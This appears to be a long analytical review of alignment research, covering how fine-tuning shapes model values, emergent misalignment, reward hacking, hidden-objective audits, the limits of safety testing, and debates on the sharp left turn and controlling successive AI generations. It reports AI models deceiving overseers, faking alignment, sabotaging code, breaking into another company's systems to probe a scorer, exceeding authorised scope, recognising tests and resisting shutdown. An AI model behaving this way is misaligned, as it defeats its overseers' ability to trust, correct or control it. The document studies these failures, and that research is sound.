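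Supervised fine-tuning changed these averages quickly, in directions that depended on the dataset. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9 percent of the training. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but Bhatia and colleagues classified the relevant examples and found that 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

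A developer could have made that count before training and predicted the direction of the change. Bhatia and colleagues made it afterwards to explain what they had seen, so it is not yet a successful forecast. It does show that a model can learn a value that nobody meant to teach it but that was visible in the data.

Itzhak and colleagues had found that the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. The difference probably comes from what the data cover. WildChat contains many answers that take or avoid a position on public questions, while ordinary instructions rarely show how much an irrelevant number should affect a decision. The base model has more influence on behaviour that the fine-tuning data don't cover.

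Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One model trained on data with 60 percent Democratic answers exaggerated that lean, with a Democratic score of 0.72 on questions the training had covered. On other questions, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the data. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering, so the relation between data and opinions also depends on how people use the model.

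*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on survey questions to match the whole spread of public opinion instead of a majority view. The average distance between the model's probabilities and the public's, measured along the scale of answers, fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on new questions from the same survey. The training carried over better to topics more closely related to those questions. This is only one very small model, but the results support the view that developers can forecast a model's opinions fairly well close to the training data.

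Preference training usually comes next. Bhatia and colleagues report that it caused "minimal to no value drift" with two popular datasets, but that wording is too strong for their own figures. Under one method, support on climate change rose by 0.27, about 70 percent of the 0.38 shift they highlight for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the other changes they list were smaller. Yang and colleagues found a similar division between the two stages in their work on flattery, and Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post that reports the same for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

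Bhatia and colleagues explain the small changes by the data. In these datasets the better and the worse answer usually differ in length, tone or style but take much the same position. The mathematics of direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows why that matters. One can split the probability of an answer into two factors,

P(answer) = P(stance) × P(wording | stance)

and the method adjusts the model according to log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer). If both answers take the same stance, P(stance) appears in both terms and cancels. The model can then lower its loss without changing how often it takes that stance, although its stance may still shift as a side effect, because the two factors share weights.

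To test the explanation, the researchers created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When training favoured the supporting answers, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, and SimPO, a related method, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older form of reinforcement learning, left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When training favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

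So preference training can change a model's values if the paired responses differ in the relevant respect. The size of the change depends on the method, its settings and the model's existing beliefs. This supports the optimists' claim that developers can steer values, but only on matters they know to include in the data.

### Side effects of narrow training

Training can also change behaviour that the examples never mention. Liu and colleagues trained small models only on larger "teacher" models' answers to reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions. The teachers had opposite political, educational or religious leanings, and the students picked up a little of them. On the questions the teachers' training had covered, the average gap between opposite teachers was 62.8 percentage points, and the gap between their students ranged from 1.5 to 5.6 points. In Jo's experiments, a model trained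 to match people's answers on the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming side effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The group discovered the effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

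*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. This suggests that researchers' theories had not prepared them for it, although being surprised by a result is different from having made a forecast that failed. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

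In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar after more realistic training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training. The model cheated, as they expected. To their surprise, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

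### Forecasting where the bad behaviour spreads

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that its spread can be predicted from the base model. They fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on one of Turner and colleagues' sets of bad advice, in 12 combinations. For each test question x, they calculated how far it was from the training data inside the model before the harmful training:

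distance = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the base model's internal activity at the end of the question, and μ is the average activity over the training questions. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors being compared point in the same direction, so similar questions have a distance near zero.

The test set had 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, and GPT-5.4 scored the trained models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). Answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across the 12 combinations. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern was not simply due to some questions getting worse answers regardless of training.

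That correlation says less about individual questions than it seems to. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the evilness in each group, which removes much of the scatter. They also report an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of −0.718. If they calculated it from the group averages, and if the scatter is independent from one question to the next, the correlation for single questions would be

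−1 / √(1 + 20 × (1/0.718² − 1)) ≈ −0.22

The distance would then help identify which kinds of question are at risk, but it would be a poor guide to any one answer. GPT-5.4's scores are also noisy, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the researchers' own hand ratings of 200 answers.

Li and colleagues could calculate the distances before the harmful training, so the method can in principle make forecasts, but they chose some of its details after seeing the results. They report the correlation at the layer of each network where it was strongest, although many other layers gave a similar pattern. They also kept only questions that another model, told to be evil, had answered in an evil way. On an unfiltered set, the average correlation for four models trained on insecure code was still about −0.75, so the filter does not seem to have created the correlation.

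A bigger limitation is that the distance predicts where misalignment will appear but not whether it will. Every question is also some distance from the average position of a harmless dataset. Before Betley and colleagues discovered that the training causes misalignment, a researcher with this formula could have ranked the questions correctly and still expected good answers to all of them.

The method also fails for small changes of wording. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average evilness of the answers by more than 50 points, and distance hardly predicted these changes. The researchers then fitted a direction in the base model's activity that did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. This direction can predict how a misaligned model will answer reworded questions, but it wasn't available before training because they fitted it to the trained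 model's evilness scores.

Li and colleagues also found that details developers might consider unimportant can have large effects. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Earlier work had found an internal direction that seemed common to models with emergent misalignment, and removing it reduced the bad behaviour. But when Li and colleagues found such a direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent.

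The researchers also offer their results as evidence against the explanation that the model adopts an evil character. On average, models that were only told to be evil showed almost no relation between distance and evilness, but the four models tested differed widely. In one of them, the correlation was about −0.66 when it was told to be evil and −0.65 after harmful training. The results are therefore weak evidence against the character explanation, and an evil character might show more strongly in familiar contexts anyway.

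### Inoculation and the role of chance

Inoculation prompting, which presents bad behaviour in training as something the developers asked for, can limit such side effects. In the Anthropic study of cheating, it stopped the wider misalignment even though the model still learned to cheat.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a 120-billion-parameter model earlier, between pretraining and post-training. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that behave badly in that mode and normally elsewhere. Next they trained it to give risky advice, with a standing instruction that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that instruction.

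This roughly halved the misalignment. On questions like those in training, the misalignment rate was 21 percent, compared with 49 percent for a model that received the same instruction but had never read the documents. On tests of broader misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Harmless features of the training examples, such as writing in German, still carried over. Inoculation prompting, which is much simpler, did better on the familiar questions and about equally well on the broader tests.

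The researchers also could not explain how some of their choices affected the method's results. Adding documents helped up to 300 million tokens, but with 1.8 billion tokens the rate on familiar questions was 38 percent. The same recipe did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters, and on one with 550 billion it reduced only the broader misalignment. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "sandbox" mode, without the special token, raised its rate on familiar questions from 21 to 38 percent, and using the word "quarantine" instead raised it to 51 percent.

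Chance played a larger part when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Misalignment began at very different times in runs that differed only in their seed. It stayed close to zero in every run that used the most varied set of documents. With each of the other sets, and with inoculation prompting, misalignment spread to ordinary conditions in at least one run. An average over such runs can be misleading. If misalignment is near zero in half of them and near 80 percent in the rest, the average is about 40 percent, even though no run is close to that level.

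In other runs, the researchers also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions. Its ability to follow them improved steadily and at a similar pace across seeds. But misalignment became partly tied to the format, so adding such instructions to a question made bad answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, which may explain the irregular onset. Suppose the rewarded behaviour is giving dangerous advice, and the model at first does this once in 1,000 attempts. One run in ten will find the behaviour within about 105 attempts, and another one in ten will need more than 2,300. Once the behaviour has earned a reward, it becomes more common and earns more. Following instructions earns some reward from the beginning. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on this kind of search, because every run sees the same examples. The search may also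 be why reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning made two of Liu and colleagues' three models more variable, although it made the third less variable.

### Whether either side predicted these results

Emergent misalignment only weakly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It was a surprise, and their argument leads one to expect surprises, but almost any unexpected result would have fitted the argument equally well. Their account of proxies better describes Liu and colleagues' option numbers, which correlated with political opinions in training and came to replace them. In emergent misalignment, the model learned something broader than its examples required, and people could easily recognise it as bad, so it doesn't much resemble an obscure goal that nobody would have thought of.

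Belrose predicted that an AI would acquire the values a psychologist watching its training would expect. Bhatia and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since mostly neutral examples produced a mostly neutral model. The prediction is harder to apply to insecure code, which a psychologist might attribute to carelessness as easily as to malice. The experts in the survey evidently didn't find malice the obvious answer beforehand, though it looks obvious now.

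The results count against the strongest version of each view. Changing the data would not move opinions so regularly from one side to the other, and different seeds would not agree so well, if training produced values at random from everything compatible with good scores. But the accidental opinions in WildChat and Alpaca, and the sabotage that Anthropic's researchers did not expect, are hard to reconcile with the view that following the gradient is enough to give developers the values they intended.

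These regularities are strongest for supervised fine-tuning, on questions close to the examples. Results were least predictable for reinforcement learning on behaviour that was rare at first, and for the effects of narrow training on distant subjects. Companies have been adding reinforcement learning faster than academic experiments have tested it. Li and colleagues' distance measure has so far been tried only on supervised fine-tuning. A fair test of it would be to fix the layer and the questions and publish the ranking before training the model.

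## How much confidence tests can give, and whether it extends to more capable systems

Developers can test a finished model before releasing it, whatever they could have predicted from its training. How much confidence a passed test justifies depends mainly on how often a model with the wrong values would also pass.

### What a pass is worth

By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intended values) / P(pass | proxy)

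Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have the intended values or a proxy for them, and that a model with the intended values passes a test 99 percent of the time. If a model with the proxy passes 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model has the intended values from 50 percent to 51 percent. If a model with the proxy passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises that confidence to 91 percent. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update resembled the first case, since a flattering model could do about as well on them as an honest one.

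Failing the weak test is more informative than passing it. A model with the intended values fails 1 percent of the time and a model with the proxy fails 5 percent of the time, so a single failure lowers the developer's confidence that the model has the intended values from 50 percent to 17 percent.

More tests help if their results are independent. Ten independent passes on the weak test raise confidence to 60 percent, and two on the strong test raise it to 99 percent. But suppose one in ten models with the proxy passes every test of this kind, and the other nine fail every one. The first pass still raises confidence to 91 percent, but later passes do not raise it further, because any model with the proxy that passed once will pass again.

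The result also depends on how likely the developer thought the intended values were before testing. Someone who gave them a 1 percent chance should raise that to 9 percent after a pass on the strong test, while someone who started at 99 percent should end at 99.9 percent. Tests like these won't get optimists and pessimists to agree unless bad models almost never pass, so the arguments about inductive bias still matter, even to people who plan to test everything.

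Developers can also use tests to estimate how often a model misbehaves. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.1 percent. This bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. The CoinRun agent could have passed 3,000 more levels with the coin at the right-hand end without showing any interest in coins. If 1 percent of real use consists of situations that the trials left out, the bound on failures across all use rises to about 1.1 percent, because the trials put no limit on failures in that 1 percent.

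The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the 3,000 trials are really 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings of each, and rewording never changes the result, they give only as much evidence as 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent. Even a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, which would be excellent for flattery, could be too high for more serious failures. A model that had 1,000 independent chances to disable its own safeguards, and did so at that rate, would have a 63 percent probability of disabling them at least once. Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere, which weakens all of this evidence.

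*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the safety document Anthropic published with that model, points out that the evaluators judging the test results come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Two evaluators that each miss 20 percent of bad behaviour would together miss 4 percent if their errors were independent, but still 20 percent if they had the same blind spots. The critique adds that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

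### Searching for a hidden objective

Looking inside a model could expose a proxy that its behaviour conceals. To test how well this works, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made one. They first trained a model on invented documents about biases that reward models were said to have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases without revealing that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit other biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of specific behaviours.

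Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

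This result supports Belrose and Pope's view that access to a model's insides is a real advantage. But with only three successes in three attempts, the 95 percent lower bound on the true success rate is 37 percent. If audits find a bad objective three quarters of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit raises confidence that the model has no bad objective from 50 percent to 80 percent. If they find it only 37 percent of the time, that confidence rises only to 61 percent.

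The researchers had also put the objective into the model using documents that the successful teams could search. A proxy that arose by itself might leave no such evidence, and auditors of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find.

### How Anthropic argues from its tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on four kinds of evidence taken together. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. Its experience with adversarially designed training and its knowledge of the training these models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

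Whether four moderate grounds add up to a strong conclusion depends on how much they overlap. As an illustration, suppose that "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance of misalignment and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and that each ground would bring someone there from even odds. If the grounds are independent, the odds of misalignment after all four are

(20/80)² × (35/65)² ≈ 0.018

or a probability of about 2 percent. If they all rely on the same assumption, the probability could stay near 20 percent. One possible shared assumption is that Anthropic's researchers would have noticed misalignment in the earlier models. A kind of misalignment that their methods cannot detect would make both the company's past experience and its current assessment look reassuring.

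The company's case rests only partly on its models' values. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. If there were a 5 percent chance of bad values, a 20 percent chance that a model with bad values could act on them undetected, and a 40 percent chance that the remaining safeguards would fail, the risk would be 0.4 percent. These invented figures show how a company can be fairly unsure of a model's values and still consider a release safe. This argument will weaken as models become more capable, because the second and third probabilities are likely to rise.

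Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Its models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Its models' abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, which is close to what the pessimists predict.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the argument. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR says that it did not change any of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review. Reviewers working on these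 terms can find gaps in an argument, but they cannot check whether the experiments behind it came out as the company says. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) described the alignment risk of the company's most capable general-access model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. On 1 September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. Anthropic said it had become more uncertain because of recently disclosed incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

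Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, though it says the testing still has limits.

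This is good evidence that developers can correct faults once they know about them, as Belrose argues. However, some of the new scenarios came from incidents that had already happened. Anthropic also keeps the risk rating at "low" in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), rather than returning it to "very low", despite the best audit score yet. That caution makes sense, because a surprising failure can lower confidence more than many passes on a familiar kind of test can raise it.

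The same document shows why no single audit score can summarise a model's values. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. In long conversations, its results improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

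How to interpret the Hugging Face break-in depends heavily on the agents' motives. METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That motive resembles those of Redwood Research's fitness-seekers, whose goal is reward or something close to it. Pessimists can point out that nobody wanted agents to care about the scorer enough to attack another company. Optimists can answer that the motive was recognisable and closely related to the training, so developers could have known to look for it. Both are right, but the evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about what the agents did, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its choices.

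Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within the scope the company authorised in internal tests. OpenAI had discovered GPT-4o's fault only after release, so this case supports the optimists' faith in testing. It also shows that a leading developer can train a model that doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, even though the developer presumably wanted it to.

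### Whether values extend as far as abilities

All of these tests concern existing models. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that such results will stop being informative after the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities outrun its good behaviour.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. It teaches them to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let the operators remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems becomes able to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering. What it learned about thinking accurately still works, but it begins to resist being shut down and deceives the operators when that is useful.

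Soares, like Yudkowsky, argues that errors in a system's thinking are more likely to be corrected than errors in its goals. He compares accurate thinking to a well that systems slide into, because many kinds of training reinforce it. In his view, nothing similar pulls their goals toward what people want, and instrumental convergence gives a more capable system reasons to resist shutdown.

A small calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose each step of experience adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to a system's beliefs, and another to its goals. Contact with reality also removes a tenth of the accumulated error in beliefs at each step, while nothing corrects the goals. After 100 steps, the typical error in beliefs has levelled off at about 2.3, while the typical error in goals is 10 and still growing.

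The result assumes that nothing corrects the goals. During training, people and reward models do correct them, at least when they can see that something is wrong. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a more limited claim that fits this better. It argues that the preference for simplicity in neural network training helps smart behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour. On this view, the main obstacle isn't that an AI will be confused about what its supervisors want.

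For that reason, Soares isn't reassured when language models do well on moral dilemmas. He notes that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but a much smarter chimp would be no more likely than a much smarter squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for genetic fitness. He expects models to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, which would create a false sense of security.

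If AI systems are equally likely to pass tests whether or not a sharp left turn is coming, their passes are no evidence either way. Soares admits that people who are sceptical now will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI cross certain thresholds of ability without a turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds, so it is hard to say how much the progress since 2022 should count against his view.

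### Millidge's opposite claim

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, so an AI's grasp of values should extend further than its ability to act.

His evidence from machine learning is that a reward model often needs only a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers put much less effort into it than into the model that acts. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, because people love to discuss them. In theoretical computer science, checking a proof is often easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. He thinks most human problems come from not knowing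 what one wants or being unable to achieve it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

Millidge adds that an AI can be cautious about values in a way that it cannot be about abilities. If it isn't sure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and do something else, but to achieve anything in an uncertain world, it has to take the right risks. Treating uncertain outcomes as bad is a sensible rule for an AI that knows when it is uncertain, but it doesn't protect against confident mistakes. An AI that invents entirely new options might also be uncertain about nearly all of them, which would tempt its developers to relax the rule.

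The comparison with proofs works less well for values. A proof checker applies fixed rules and reaches the right answer however strange the proof is, but nobody has a similar way to check whether a new social arrangement would be good.

Even an accurate judge can fail when a capable system searches for the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000 would do very well in most tests, but a system that searched through 100,000 bad plans would find about ten that the judge approved. Millidge acknowledges this danger, especially when the acting system is much more powerful than the reward model and nothing restrains it from exploiting the judge's errors. He also says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an AI that learn habits directly from reward.

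Millidge makes a good case that advanced AI will understand human values. Soares agrees but is concerned about whether the AI will act on them. If developers can make a system consult an accurate judge and obey its verdict, Millidge's argument shows that the judge could guide it well beyond the tasks that people know how to do. In his account of this view, Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. Developers would still have to connect the judge's verdicts to the system's motives firmly enough for the connection to last.

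### Systems that work out new things for themselves

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes tries to reconcile the two claims. He thinks the answer depends on whether an AI can learn by itself without limit. This requires producing new ideas, telling which are good, and building on the good ones indefinitely. AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess, could do this because a program determined who had won each game. Mathematicians can do it without an outside checker because they have a sense of which ideas are plausible, and that sense improves with practice.

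When he wrote, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models did not have this full set of abilities to any significant degree, though he warned more than once that this could change quickly. They could produce ideas and often judge them, but they couldn't permanently add what they worked out to their own knowledge. He also argued that Pope's account of human progress focuses on how people pass on ideas and leaves out how they choose among them and build on the best.

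Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, so he replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a learning brain and sensible innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, tests her design in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their innate drives are the same, but she would have found it very hard to foresee the behaviour they now lead to.

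Ev is closer to an AI developer than natural selection is, because she chose the drives on purpose and tested the result. But her tests could not cover the situations people later created for themselves. Pope objected to the evolution analogy, arguing that the human takeoff came from a one-time change, the arrival of culture. Byrnes replies that people are still producing new technology and ideas, so Ev would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years.

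For the same reason, Byrnes favours testing before release but doesn't think it can justify high confidence in such a system. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind directly, yet he is radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the distant future. He thinks supervising the system while it runs would help much more, because developers don't have to leave an AI alone for 100,000 years, as Ev did with people.

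He considers several reasons for optimism. People might stay involved in every step of an AI's discoveries and explain what they want as new options appear. People used AI roughly this way when he wrote, but he expects developers to build systems that don't need such involvement. An AI's good motives might also survive its discoveries, and it might use its creativity only on the tasks people gave it. He thinks this approach is neither safe by default nor doomed, and that the outcome depends on how the AI works. Developers might also make the intended goal an explicit part of the AI's motivation, which Ev could not do. He leans toward pessimism about this too, because the goal would have to survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world, and no precedent shows whether it would.

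Byrnes also doubts that obedience would be enough for a good future. Governments sometimes fund dangerous research on viruses, so an AI that only did what powerful institutions wanted might help with it. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need good judgement of its own, and Millidge's argument offers less support for that, because it relies on human preferences to guide the AI. Byrnes mentions that developers could instead give an AI human-like social and moral drives and accept whatever it comes to value, much as people already leave the future to the next generation. He doesn't think current training would produce such an AI by default.

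One reader objected that language models get a far more detailed specification of human values than Ev gave people, including court cases, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. The reader also expected each new model to be only slightly more capable than the last, which would give developers time to fix what was missing. Byrnes answered that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and without anyone outside giving them better training. Steady progress from larger models and better data does not show how that kind of improvement would go in AI. The reader accepted the distinction but would still be surprised if a turn came without warning in a world of continuous progress.

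The reader's point about detail is a good one, since Ev had only a few crude drives to work with. Detail makes the intended values easier to learn. It is harder to say whether those values would last through years of independent discovery, and tests on models that don't yet learn this way provide little evidence.

### Whether each generation can control the next

Belrose and Pope argue that developers never have to extrapolate across a large jump in capability, because each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. They say this can probably continue "indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, quotes the passage in the comments on Byrnes's 2023 reply.

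Each step in the chain has to be very reliable. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of successfully passing control to the next, ten in a row succeed about 90 percent of the time. To keep the total risk over ten generations at 1 percent, each step can fail only about once in 1,000 times. Failures might not be permanent, though. If 5 percent of generations that follow a good one are bad, and developers repair half of the bad ones in the next generation, about 91 percent of generations are good in the long run. This works only if a bad generation doesn't prevent the repair.

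Greenblatt accepts the argument if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. He objects that developers might achieve something weaker, using monitoring and other safeguards to prevent the new systems from causing a catastrophe while getting a lot of useful work out of them. Suppose every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned and will turn on people once it gets tasks that are extremely hard for a human to check. Developers could control the first such generation by giving it only work that people can check. But they could not trust that generation to supervise an even smarter one, and people would be even less able to supervise it themselves.

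With strong alignment, each generation of AI systems provides a trustworthy supervisor for the next, whereas with weaker control the systems get smarter but their most capable trustworthy supervisor stays the same. Greenblatt's example shows that good results from safeguards aren't enough to establish Belrose and Pope's conclusion, though it doesn't show that AI will be secretly misaligned.

Sam Marks, who later led the hidden-objective audit, agreed with Greenblatt in the same discussion. He thought this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and that a risk below 1 percent didn't seem right without a concrete plan for the chain. He also said a modest increase in ability might bring a large change in behaviour, because training can reward a model for tricking its overseers only once the model is skilled enough to get away with it.

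Suppose a successful trick earns a model 1 extra point of reward and a failed one costs it 9. If tricks succeed with probability s, the average gain from trying is

s − 9(1 − s)

which is positive only when s is above 0.9. At a success rate of 85 percent, a trick loses half a point on average and training discourages it. At 95 percent it gains half a point and training encourages it. The older model could pass every test of honesty, and for good reason, while the same training made its slightly more capable successor dishonest. Developers could respond by making tricks harder or penalties larger, provided they notice that some tricks are succeeding.

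Greenblatt still sees a use for weaker control. Systems at about human level could do safety research quickly and in large numbers, and might find a method that works for much smarter ones. He warns that this could require the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. Finishing in three years would take AI systems doing the work of 50,000 such people. He is somewhat optimistic if developers can delay more dangerous systems for one to three years at a critical point. But he puts the risk of catastrophe from human-level systems themselves at around 15 percent on the default path, partly because companies would run so many of them at high speed.

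Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that other AI systems would be working just as fast on building more powerful AI, so speeding everyone up might not help. Greenblatt answered that safety research could still finish first if a lasting solution takes less work than building an AI that nobody can control. Nobody knows whether it does. AI labour on the scale he describes also isn't available yet, at least by Anthropic's account of Opus 5.5. The company says the model is still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.
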